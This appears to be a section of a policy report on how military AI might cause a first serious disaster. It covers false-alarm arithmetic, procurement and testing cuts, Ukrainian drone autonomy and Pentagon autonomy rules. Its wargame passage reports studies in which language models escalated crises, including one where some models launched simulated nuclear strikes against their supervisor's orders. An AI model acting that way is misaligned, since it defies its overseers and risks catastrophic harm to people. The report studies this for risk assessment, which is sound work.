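According to *Patriot hype patriot reality* (2003), an Army document recorded 23 Iraqi launches. The board's figure of nine counts only those that threatened areas the Patriots were defending. The board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, while the U.S. Army claimed that all nine were.

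Let *N* be the number of friendly flights, *M* the number of enemy missiles, *f* the chance that the software wrongly flags a friendly flight and *h* the chance that it correctly flags a missile. Then the share of alarms that are false is

*fN* / (*fN* + *hM*).

The table takes *N* as 41,000 and *M* as nine, and assumes that the software never misses a missile, so *h* is 1.

| False alarm rate per friendly flight | Expected false alarms | Real targets | Share of alarms that are false |
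|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

Even at a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 friendly flights, nearly a third of the software's alarms are false. A crew that approved every alarm would fire at about four friendly aircraft. Counting all 23 Iraqi launches as targets would lower the share of alarms that are false to 15%, but the same number of friendly aircraft would be in danger.

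The actual result was close to this. Scharre counts 11 Patriot engagements, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft, or one shootdown for every 20,500 friendly flights. The comparison is rough because the phantom missile of 2 April may not have been a misidentified aircraft, and because one aircraft could come into view many times with about 60 batteries deployed. The board put the possible sightings in the millions. The Patriots therefore shot down two friendly aircraft even though their error rate per sighting must have been far below 1 in 10,000.

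The calculation also shows why the crews' training suited a different war. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the defended areas, the same four false alarms would have made up fewer than one in 200 of all alarms, and trusting the software would have been sensible. A crew needs to know the mix of friends and enemies in the sky as well as the accuracy of its equipment.

Standing orders can make this harder. When the Vincennes fired, the guidance for US forces in the Gulf was to treat every aircraft track that began in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", even though airliners used the same airports as fighters. Crist said the guidance would be corrected.

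Civilian software also produces many false alarms when its targets are rare, as in screening for a cancer that few patients have. But a worrying scan usually leads to another test, so these false alarms cost money and cause anxiety far more often than they kill.

### What an enemy does to accuracy

An image recogniser is trained on example images, and its stated accuracy is an average over test images that usually resemble the training ones. In a war, the enemy partly controls the images it receives. Suppose it misclassifies 2% of ordinary vehicles and 40% of disguised ones. If the enemy disguises half its vehicles, the error rate rises from 2% to 21% without any change to the software.

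Military AI can fail even when the enemy does nothing to confuse it. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also warn that if engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes trials in temperate Europe, it may get worse in the tropics, even if its training data included tropical scenes. Such failures are hard to notice, partly because the software may be just as confident when it is wrong. Scharre describes a study in which image recognisers labelled patterns of static and wavy lines as animals, with more than 99.6% confidence.

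The best-known accuracy figures for a military system in use are Pentagon figures for object recognition in the Maven Smart System, which Bloomberg reported in 2024. The software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. Image recognition has improved since then, so 60% is not a reliable estimate of Maven's accuracy today. The more lasting lesson is that a single average can hide a large drop in accuracy in bad conditions.

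Those percentages also don't measure how often the software would mistake a civilian object for a target. If a recogniser misses 40 tanks in 100, those misses do not by themselves kill civilians. A recogniser that finds 95 tanks in 100 but also labels one bus in 500 as a tank could be far more dangerous in a city, where there are many more buses than tanks. For the forecast, the false alarm rate where the software is used matters more than the headline accuracy.

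Many of the tricks an enemy uses against target-recognition software are meant to make it miss real targets. Camouflage hides a launcher, and a plywood decoy draws a missile away from one. Neither directly makes an attack on a crowded building more likely. The indirect effect is more worrying, because if the enemy disguises launchers as delivery lorries, the other side may set its software to flag lorries, most of which will be real. An enemy could also hack a fleet of autonomous weapons and turn them on their owners, which Scharre warns could mean "mass fratricide".

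The record supports the adversary premise less firmly than the lethality premise. No enemy tricked the machines on the *Vincennes*, in the Patriot batteries or at Lohatla. In the first two cases, the enemy contributed mainly by making crews afraid and short of time.

### When the other side responds

An error can escalate if an opponent mistakes it for a deliberate attack. This happened on a small scale in Iraq the day after the Tornado was shot down. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot thought the radar belonged to an enemy missile battery and destroyed it. Nobody died, and the pilot and the Patriot crew could sort out the mistake afterwards because they were in the same military.

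Hostile states would find that harder. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous border patrol that misreads warning shots as an attack and returns fire. The soldiers on the other side would know only that someone had shot at them. Their government might ask for an explanation, but a state that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. If the other side retaliated when it would have held fire had it known about the error, its retaliation would be a false engagement too. Under the working definition, the deaths on both sides could then count as part of one closely linked chain.

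Researchers have tested language models for a similar tendency in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had a language model choose the moves of eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days. The 27 possible actions ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, and each had an escalation score. The researchers ran ten simulations for each combination of five models and three starting situations. Every model escalated at first.

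*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that the models in that study chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but that most of them occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. It also describes a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 newer models tested launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning ability did not solve the problem.

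Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios and found large differences between them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary users could reduce the problem. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' game from its neutral starting point with one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran it ten times for each change. One change adjusted the "temperature", which controls how random the model's word choices are. Another added fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

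| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation helped much less, cutting the average by 8%. With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear actions. Without it, the model averaged 0.08 per nation per game, or about six across all eight nations and ten games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

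Their result is good evidence that the settings matter and that alarming scores from one set-up do not carry over to another, but it is weaker evidence of safety. Escalation still rose over the 14 days under every change they tested, and ten games are too few to rule out a nuclear choice that happens once in 1,000. A low temperature also makes a model more consistent, which does not help if it consistently chooses a bad action. The game also did not measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so a model could score well by giving in to every threat.

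Newer models have since replaced all the ones in these studies. The studies also had language models play heads of government, whereas staff officers mostly use them for drafts and advice. The experiments therefore suggest that models could give bad advice in a crisis, but they do not show how often leaders would follow it.

### Whether precision lowers the total

The argument against both premises is that software may make war less deadly overall. Human crews kill people they shouldn't too, by mistake and sometimes on purpose. Scharre, who worries about accidents with autonomous weapons, also says that precision-guided weapons have dramatically reduced civilian casualties. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over bases, automatically marks no-fire zones around friendly aircraft more reliably than its operators could. The operators still check each target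 before the system fires.

Using machines can also keep soldiers out of danger, which lets the soldiers wait longer before firing. The captain of the *Vincennes* fired because he believed his ship and crew were about to be attacked. Waiting another minute on an uncrewed ship would have risked only a machine, and the aircraft would have flown past. But commanders may send uncrewed weapons to places where they wouldn't send people, and each extra mission adds another chance of error.

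The argument about precision may well be right about total deaths, but the forecast could still be correct. Suppose that in a campaign of 1,000 strikes, human planners make 20 unrelated mistakes, each killing four civilians, for a total of 80 deaths. With software, the same campaign has five mistaken strikes, all caused by one flaw in the recogniser, and each kills 12 civilians, for a total of 60. The software has saved 20 lives, but it has also caused a serious AI disaster, because fixing the flaw after the first mistaken strike would have prevented the other four.

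## Checking how fast systems reach the field and how well they are tested

People who doubt that war will speed up the adoption of AI point out that armed forces buy slowly and test what they buy. There is good evidence both for and against this objection, but the evidence on each side mostly concerns different systems. For example, an air force acquires a new fighter jet very differently from a new version of a language model.

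### The normal route and the ways round it

A major American weapon normally starts as a written requirement. Officials compare ways of meeting it, pick a design and set cost, schedule and performance targets early. A contractor then develops the weapon, engineers and later soldiers test it, and full production starts only after those tests. Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. At that pace, a programme that began in 2026 would deliver in 2038 or later. If a weapon causes a serious AI disaster before then, it will probably be one that already exists or one that took a quicker route.

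A military programme can take a decade without devoting much of that time to safety, because delays can have other causes. GAO traces delays across the Pentagon partly to rigid requirements and immature technology. The Army has tried three times in eight years to buy an augmented-reality headset for soldiers, and GAO reports that none is ready for operations.

Since 2020, managers have been able to choose among six routes or combine them. One is for urgent needs. Another, the middle tier of acquisition, is for rapid prototyping and fielding and should take five years. It often takes longer, because 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with technology that was not ready. GAO found that some middle-tier programmes end without producing anything a soldier could use. This is mainly wasteful, but it would become a safety problem if a war broke out and commanders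 took the prototypes anyway.

Pentagon officials want to field systems even faster. In a November 2025 strategy, they proposed looking for a new route to deliver whole "kill chains", the linked sensors, software and weapons used to find and hit a target. They noted that no fully funded route yet does this within 24 months of a request from commanders.

Software can already reach the field much faster than that. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed services to prefer a separate acquisition route for the software in all their weapons. Developers on this route release a small working version, test it, collect users' comments and release another. A missile launcher that took 12 years to arrive can therefore get a new target classifier without a new weapons programme. Commercial models are quicker still, because companies have already built them for civilian customers.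 The 12-year average is a good guide to when new aircraft and ships will appear, but existing ones can get new AI much sooner.

### What happened to Replicator

The Replicator programme tested whether pressure from senior leaders could get hardware into the field faster. The Pentagon announced it on 28 August 2023, promising to field thousands of uncrewed vehicles, cheap enough to lose in large numbers, within two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), officials drew on the war in Ukraine, where by some estimates Ukrainian forces were using as many as 10,000 such systems a month.

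By August 2025, the programme had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters", according to T.S. Allen, who had directed its first phase. Speaking at a public event, he also suggested that thousands more were on contract (DefenseScoop, 2025). The exact number is classified.

Part of the trouble was technical. Several of the chosen drones repeatedly failed in testing, according to DroneXL's (2025) summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. The Pentagon has since moved Replicator to a new group under US Special Operations Command. The military analyst Bill Greenwalt had warned Congress in October 2023 that the acquisition system could meet the programme's timetable only in very limited circumstances. But supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that the programme's more important achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys such equipment.

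Replicator is some of the best evidence for the objection that militaries are slow. It had a public deadline and the backing of the deputy defence secretary, but still fell far short, partly because failures in testing held some drones back. It is weaker evidence about what happens once a war has started, because the United States was only preparing for a possible war with China. The programme was also delayed rather than cancelled, so its drones could still hit the wrong targets even if they arrive two years late.

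### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the secondary name the Defense Department now uses. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend.

Several of Hegseth's orders put this ranking into practice. The armed forces must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing suppliers. He lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not in a statute. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", which would stop suppliers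 from imposing limits stricter than the law.

The strategy also sets up seven projects with deadlines. One is to develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another is to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. Each project had six months to give users a first demonstration. Its managers must report monthly on how quickly they deploy their systems, and officials will base future funding mainly on usage and "mission impact". Hegseth did not ask for an error rate, so a project could look successful because many officers used its software, even if the software often misled them.

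Hegseth's case for speed has some merit. An older model may make more mistakes than its replacement, and soldiers can die waiting for equipment. He also wants units to try new tools in the field and report problems within days, which is a kind of testing. If each new model is better than the last, monthly updates could reduce errors. But a model can be better on average and still be worse in a particular situation, such as recognising ambulances at night, and nobody will know unless that situation is checked.

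Congress has written operational and live-fire testing into law, so the board cannot waive those requirements where they apply. It may have more freedom with the Pentagon's internal rules, which include the testing requirement in Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

The 30-day target is easier to meet than any target for hardware, because a new model can go to every user of an existing network at once. Replicator, by contrast, depended on factories, test ranges and suppliers who had to build thousands of machines. The Pentagon missed its deadline for Replicator, and it may well miss some of these deadlines too.

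### How Ukraine fields autonomy

Ukraine is a better test of wartime urgency, because its forces fight every day against an enemy that jams their radio links. Jamming cuts a pilot off from a drone just as it approaches its target, but onboard software can guide the drone the rest of the way. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot who had attacked an apparent Russian tank from 20 kilometres away said the drone could not have hit it without such guidance.

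Most of the systems that Ukrainian firms describe leave the choice of target to a person. With software from NORDA Dynamics, the pilot selects a target through the drone's camera and the software steers the drone towards it, the Christian Science Monitor reported. A module from TAF Drones takes over when the radio link fails and can track a stationary target from up to 500 metres away, according to the Kyiv Post. The P1-SUN, an interceptor that costs about $1,000, works similarly against Russian attack drones. In a demonstration that DroneXL (2026) describes, the pilot flew it towards a decoy until the decoy's shape was clear on the screen, ordered it to follow, and let go of the controls.

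This kind of autonomy can still go wrong. In January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to footage that the Institute for the Study of War (2025) examined. If the debris had been a bus, it would have been a false engagement. But the software controls the drone for only the last few hundred metres, usually near a front line that most civilians have left, and small drones carry small warheads. Thousands of such errors might occur without any one of them killing 50 people.

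Developers have held back from letting drones choose their own targets, which would be more dangerous. The institute found that both sides had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and concentrated instead on fibre-optic drones, which a pilot steers through a long cable that jamming cannot affect. Footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but never attacking camouflaged targets. The Ukrainian developer Yaroslav Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was already feasible in individual demonstrations, but that there was no sign of mass deployment.

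Long-range drones would gain most from choosing their own targets because they fly far beyond radio range. But the Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will let them do so soon, because they spend so much time over Russian cities.

By June 2026, the technology had advanced. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that Ukrainian officials described long-range drones whose software recognises military equipment in live video, marks it as a target and guides the final dive. The officials also said the software compares shape, surface texture and heat to tell real equipment from decoys. This need not contradict the Kyiv Independent's account, because people can choose an airfield before launch and leave the software to find an aircraft parked on it. The drone would then select an object, but only inside an area that somebody had already judged to be military.

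Ukraine's two reasons for holding back differ in how long they are likely to last. A drone that cannot find camouflaged guns wastes an attack, so its owners want to fix it, and each improvement weakens that reason for waiting. The other reason is the danger to civilians. When a drone hits the wrong building, its owner may lose little more than the drone, so avoiding such errors depends more on law, conscience and the opinion of allies. An army less concerned about civilians could field the same software much sooner.

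### What testing consists of

Weapons testing has two main stages. In developmental tests, engineers check whether a weapon meets its specifications, usually in controlled conditions. They might measure how often a seeker finds a truck at a set distance in clear weather. In later operational tests, ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots use the weapon in realistic conditions, often with other troops playing the enemy. A seeker can pass the first stage and fail the second because its crew misread the display or because smoke hid the truck. American law also requires live-fire tests of many weapons, to see what they do to a target or how well they survive a hit.

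Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctioning rifles in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun's failed tests. The armed services carry out most tests themselves. The office approves their plans, watches the trials and reports its findings to the defence secretary and Congress. Its independence matters because the service that tests a weapon usually wants to buy it.

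Lawyers separately check whether new weapons are legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires each member state to decide whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy has required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s.

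A legal review is a weak safeguard against rare errors. Lawyers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target and whether its effects are indiscriminate by nature. A seeker that picks the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 attacks could easily pass, because the treaty sets no maximum error rate and human crews make mistakes too. The lawyers depend on the engineers' test results. States conduct their own reviews and rarely publish them. Experts also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare".

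Learned software makes all these checks harder. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that current certification procedures were developed for conventional weapons and offer few measures suited to AI. They also warn of drift, in which a model becomes less accurate after fielding because conditions no longer resemble its training data. Unlike a shell, which will behave in much the same way six months after passing its tests, a model that learned to recognise an enemy's trucks in March may fail to recognise them in September if the enemy has covered them with nets.

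GAO recommended in December 2025 that the Pentagon bring testers in earlier and test in repeated short cycles, which would suit software that changes often. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress complained that the Pentagon had not yet carried out any of the recommendations.

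### Cuts at the test office

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. At the time, 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times (2025) reported a smaller starting staff of 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. By either count, the order removed more than half the civilians.

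Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. In November 2025, he defended a wider overhaul of procurement in similar terms: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is that a weapon with some faults may protect soldiers better than no weapon. The armed services also continue to test their weapons, so the cuts reduced the independent check on that work.

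The office later regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down 89 of the original 126 by area.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
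| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Cyber assessment has regained almost all of its posts, while land warfare has about a quarter of its former posts. The office also abolished two directorates, including one for emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The number of programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some of the programmes that left the list had finished testing or merged with others, the Pentagon had cancelled some, and the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8, and not every post involves overseeing programmes.

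Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access for about two months to a contractor's database of test results. Staff have an interest in saying their office needs more people, but the figures support their claims.

The gap in oversight is widest for middle-tier efforts, the quick route to the field. In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more. The law does not explicitly place these efforts under the office, and the office's staff worry that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

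So far, nobody has confirmed that a weapon reached troops with a fault the larger office would have caught. That is mildly reassuring, but such a fault could take years to show up, and fewer people are now looking for one. Outsiders also have less information. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had taken all of the office's unclassified annual reports off its website. A month later, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped publishing them.

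### The Navy's drone boats

In July 2025, the US Navy held a trial off California to demonstrate its leading autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another ran into its side, shot over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the accident, cited a dozen people familiar with the programme and called the accident one of several recent setbacks. According to Dawn's version of the report, the captain of a support boat had ended up in the water during a different test a few weeks earlier. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) mentions communication failures and human error as well as faulty software.

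These accidents could show that testing works. The Navy found the faults in a trial that damaged boats, rather than in a crowded strait during a war. Engineers expect prototypes to fail, and a programme that reported no failures would be more suspicious. The accidents could also be a sign of haste. Avoiding a stationary boat is a basic task, and a developer would normally want to solve it before a demonstration, especially with people in boats nearby.

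The accidents alone cannot show which reading is right, and what the Navy did next would be better evidence. If it fixed the fault, repeated the trial and made further purchases depend on the result, the testing worked. If it kept buying on the same schedule, the trial was little more than a display. The boats' fault was the kind that testing is good at finding, because it was obvious and seems to have been fairly common.

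### What a clean run of trials can prove

Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose a weapon makes an error with probability *e* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Testers who see a clean run can ask how large *e* could be before such a run would have been less than 5% likely. That means solving

(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05.

If a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its error rate *e* is close to 3/*n* for small *e*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

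| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 1,000 strikes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |

A weapon that attacks the wrong target ten times in 1,000 strikes could still pass 300 trials without an error. To show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials with no errors. If they see one error, they need about 4,700 trials in all to show the same thing.

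Whether anyone can afford this depends on the weapon. Three thousand test shots would use up $3 million worth of $1,000 interceptor drones, or $3 billion worth of $1 million missiles. Testers can save money by flying the same seeker on an aircraft many times without firing anything, or by running the software on recorded video. Both are useful, but recordings contain only the disguises that an enemy has already used.

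The trials also have to be independent, which they often aren't. Suppose testers run 100 trials at each of 30 sites, all without an error. If the software mainly fails on one type of terrain, the other 99 trials at a site add very little to the first. The testers then have closer to 30 pieces of evidence than 3,000, and the upper bound is nearer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 1,000. They would learn more from 30 well-chosen new sites than from thousands of repeats at the old ones.

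Retraining weakens the evidence further. The 3,000 trials tested the earlier version of the model, and training it to recognise a new tank can change how it classifies a tractor. Engineers can use the old recordings to check that the new version still gets those cases right, but they cannot assume that the old bound on the error rate still holds. A team that retrained its model every 30 days and wanted fresh evidence each time for an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000 would need 100 error-free trials a day.

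The same arithmetic shows how quickly a war uncovers what testing missed. At one error per 1,000 strikes, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 strikes is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%.

If one mistaken target in 50 is crowded enough for a serious AI disaster, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of such a disaster in those 1,000 strikes is about 2%. The chance would reach 50% after about 35,000 strikes. A weapon could therefore rightly pass a very demanding test and still be likely to cause a disaster over a long war.

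Testing quickly catches a weapon that fails often. If it fails in one trial in ten on average, there is a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure in 30 trials. Trials can therefore delay unreliable drones and boats for years, but they offer much less protection against the occasional attack on the wrong building.

### Which systems the brakes miss

Slow procurement and testing delay new aircraft, ships and large missiles the most. These systems take a decade or more to field, the law requires operational tests of them, and they cost enough to draw Congress's attention. Procurement and testing also slow cheap drones in peacetime, as Replicator showed, but less so in wartime. Ukraine fields new guidance software quickly, and its caution about letting drones choose targets comes more from judgments about accuracy and harm to civilians than from purchasing rules.

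Updating a weapon already in service avoids most of the delay because the hardware has passed its tests, soldiers know how to use it, and only the software changes. How much testing the new version gets depends largely on the military branch that wants it. These updates deserve particular attention because the weapon may already be widely used, so a fault could reach every battery or squadron in a few days.

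Decision support software faces the fewest obstacles to deployment. It can run on computers that a headquarters already owns, and under the January 2026 strategy its language model could be replaced within 30 days of a new commercial release. Legal reviewers may not treat it as a weapon. Its errors are also hard to detect, unlike a drone boat's collision with another boat. When the software recommends a building as a target, testers can judge the recommendation only if somebody knows what was inside. After a real strike, that may take months to establish or never become clear.

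The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends stricter checks for such uses, including independent review, logs that investigators can audit, and human-factors testing, which studies how people behave when they use a system. Human-factors tests would be especially valuable because a trial of the software alone leaves out the officers who act on its recommendations. A better trial would give officers a realistic number of recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong, and a realistic amount of time to review them, then count how many of the wrong ones the officers approved.

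## Judging what human judgment rules prevent

People who doubt that military AI will cause the first serious disaster often rely on human review, because an officer who reviews a strike may catch an error that testing missed. American policy does not require a person to approve every shot, although some of them believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop.

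### What the directive requires

The policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012. Scharre, who has since written extensively about how autonomous weapons fail, led the group that drafted it. In January 2023 the Pentagon replaced it with a revision, which Scharre (2023) examined in detail in *NOTEWORTHY*. According to Breaking Defense, the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, agreed that the policy had not changed radically and called it inadequate.

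Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons and kinds of warfare. It adds that judgment means deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone over a chosen area for two hours may therefore satisfy the rule, even though nobody sees the radar before the drone dives on it.

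The rule is flexible for good reason, because a ship's crew facing 20 incoming missiles cannot approve each interceptor in turn, and requiring them to try could get them killed. But the flexibility also makes it hard for outsiders to say in advance what the rule forbids.

Other parts of the directive are more concrete, such as the requirement that a weapon complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. These limits reduce what Scharre calls damage potential, so they could prevent a serious AI disaster even if they do not prevent the first error.

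The Department of Defense also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, whichever acquisition route a weapon takes. Its definition of fielding covers prototypes in operational use, so on paper, weapons acquired through the middle tier of acquisition cannot skip the tests. After the initial operational tests, developers must check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features. Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly, which would help them stop an error from recurring.

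The directive sets no maximum error rate. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum standards of reliability, and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A weapon that attacked the wrong target once in 1,000 strikes might meet that standard. The value of the testing requirement also depends on the quality of the tests, and Hegseth has cut the office that independently checks them.

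### Which weapons need a senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. In the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A weapon needs a new review if developers later make substantial changes to its algorithms, its intended targets or the places where it will operate.

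Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find targets, rank them and steer the missile, as long as an operator chooses the individual target or a "specific target group". A particular column of tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. The directive also exempts some autonomous weapons that defend people or vehicles under attack while an operator supervises. The rules apply to some typical systems as follows.

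| System | How the directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a truck that a pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone sent against one particular tank column | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone sent to find any tank of a given model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Supervised anti-missile battery defending a crewed base | Autonomous, but exempt | No |
| Jammer that disrupts enemy equipment without lethal or physical force | Exempt even if autonomous | No |
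| Headquarters software that recommends buildings to officers | Outside the directive if it is not a weapon system | No |
| Software agent that attacks enemy networks | Outside the directive | No |

The exemption for defensive weapons covers the kind of system behind the best-documented accidents, those of the Patriot batteries and the *Vincennes*. Exempt weapons still need tests, legal review and ordinary approval.

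Decision-support software is a larger gap. If an officer approves a building from a list and a guided missile hits it, the missile is semi-autonomous and doesn't need senior review, the directive's strictest check. That review also doesn't cover the software that put the building on the list, even though such software can suggest hundreds of targets a day. The software may not count as a weapon system, in which case the directive's testing rules don't apply to it either. Other Pentagon policies may still cover it.

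CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) would close this gap by treating the whole kill chain, including the software that selects targets, as a weapon system. The best argument for this is that a strike on the wrong target kills the same people whether the error began in a missile's seeker or in a database. But headquarters software changes often, and if three of the Pentagon's most senior officials had to approve every new model, they might delay useful corrections or start approving updates without reading much about them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) favours a more modest update of the definitions.

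The directive has excluded cyber weapons since 2012. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, defended the exclusion in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) by saying that other policies already govern them. Those policies may be enough for a tool whose operator chooses each network, but they are less reassuring for the self-directed agents that Dubber and Lazar expect, which could spread from a military network to a hospital.

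The public has little evidence of how well the senior review works. In 2019, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed one, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that officials had repeatedly declined since the revision to say which weapons had gone through it. Secrecy about new weapons is normal, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have rejected many dangerous designs or none.

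The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The waiver clause covers the senior review but not the directive's separate section on testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver and report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These laws make it harder to waive the review quietly, but they still allow waivers for urgent needs, which are most likely to arise during a war.

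### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the update was due in early September. Anyone making a forecast for 2027 or later would therefore need to check whether the 2023 rules still apply.

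Frequent revision could improve safety, because annual reviews would let officials respond to accidents. The 2012 text stayed in place for more than ten years while image recognition changed almost completely. The memorandum also holds commanders at every level personally accountable for their obligations under it, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). But the memorandum's purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI, and 90 days is not long to work out how a rule change would affect rare errors.

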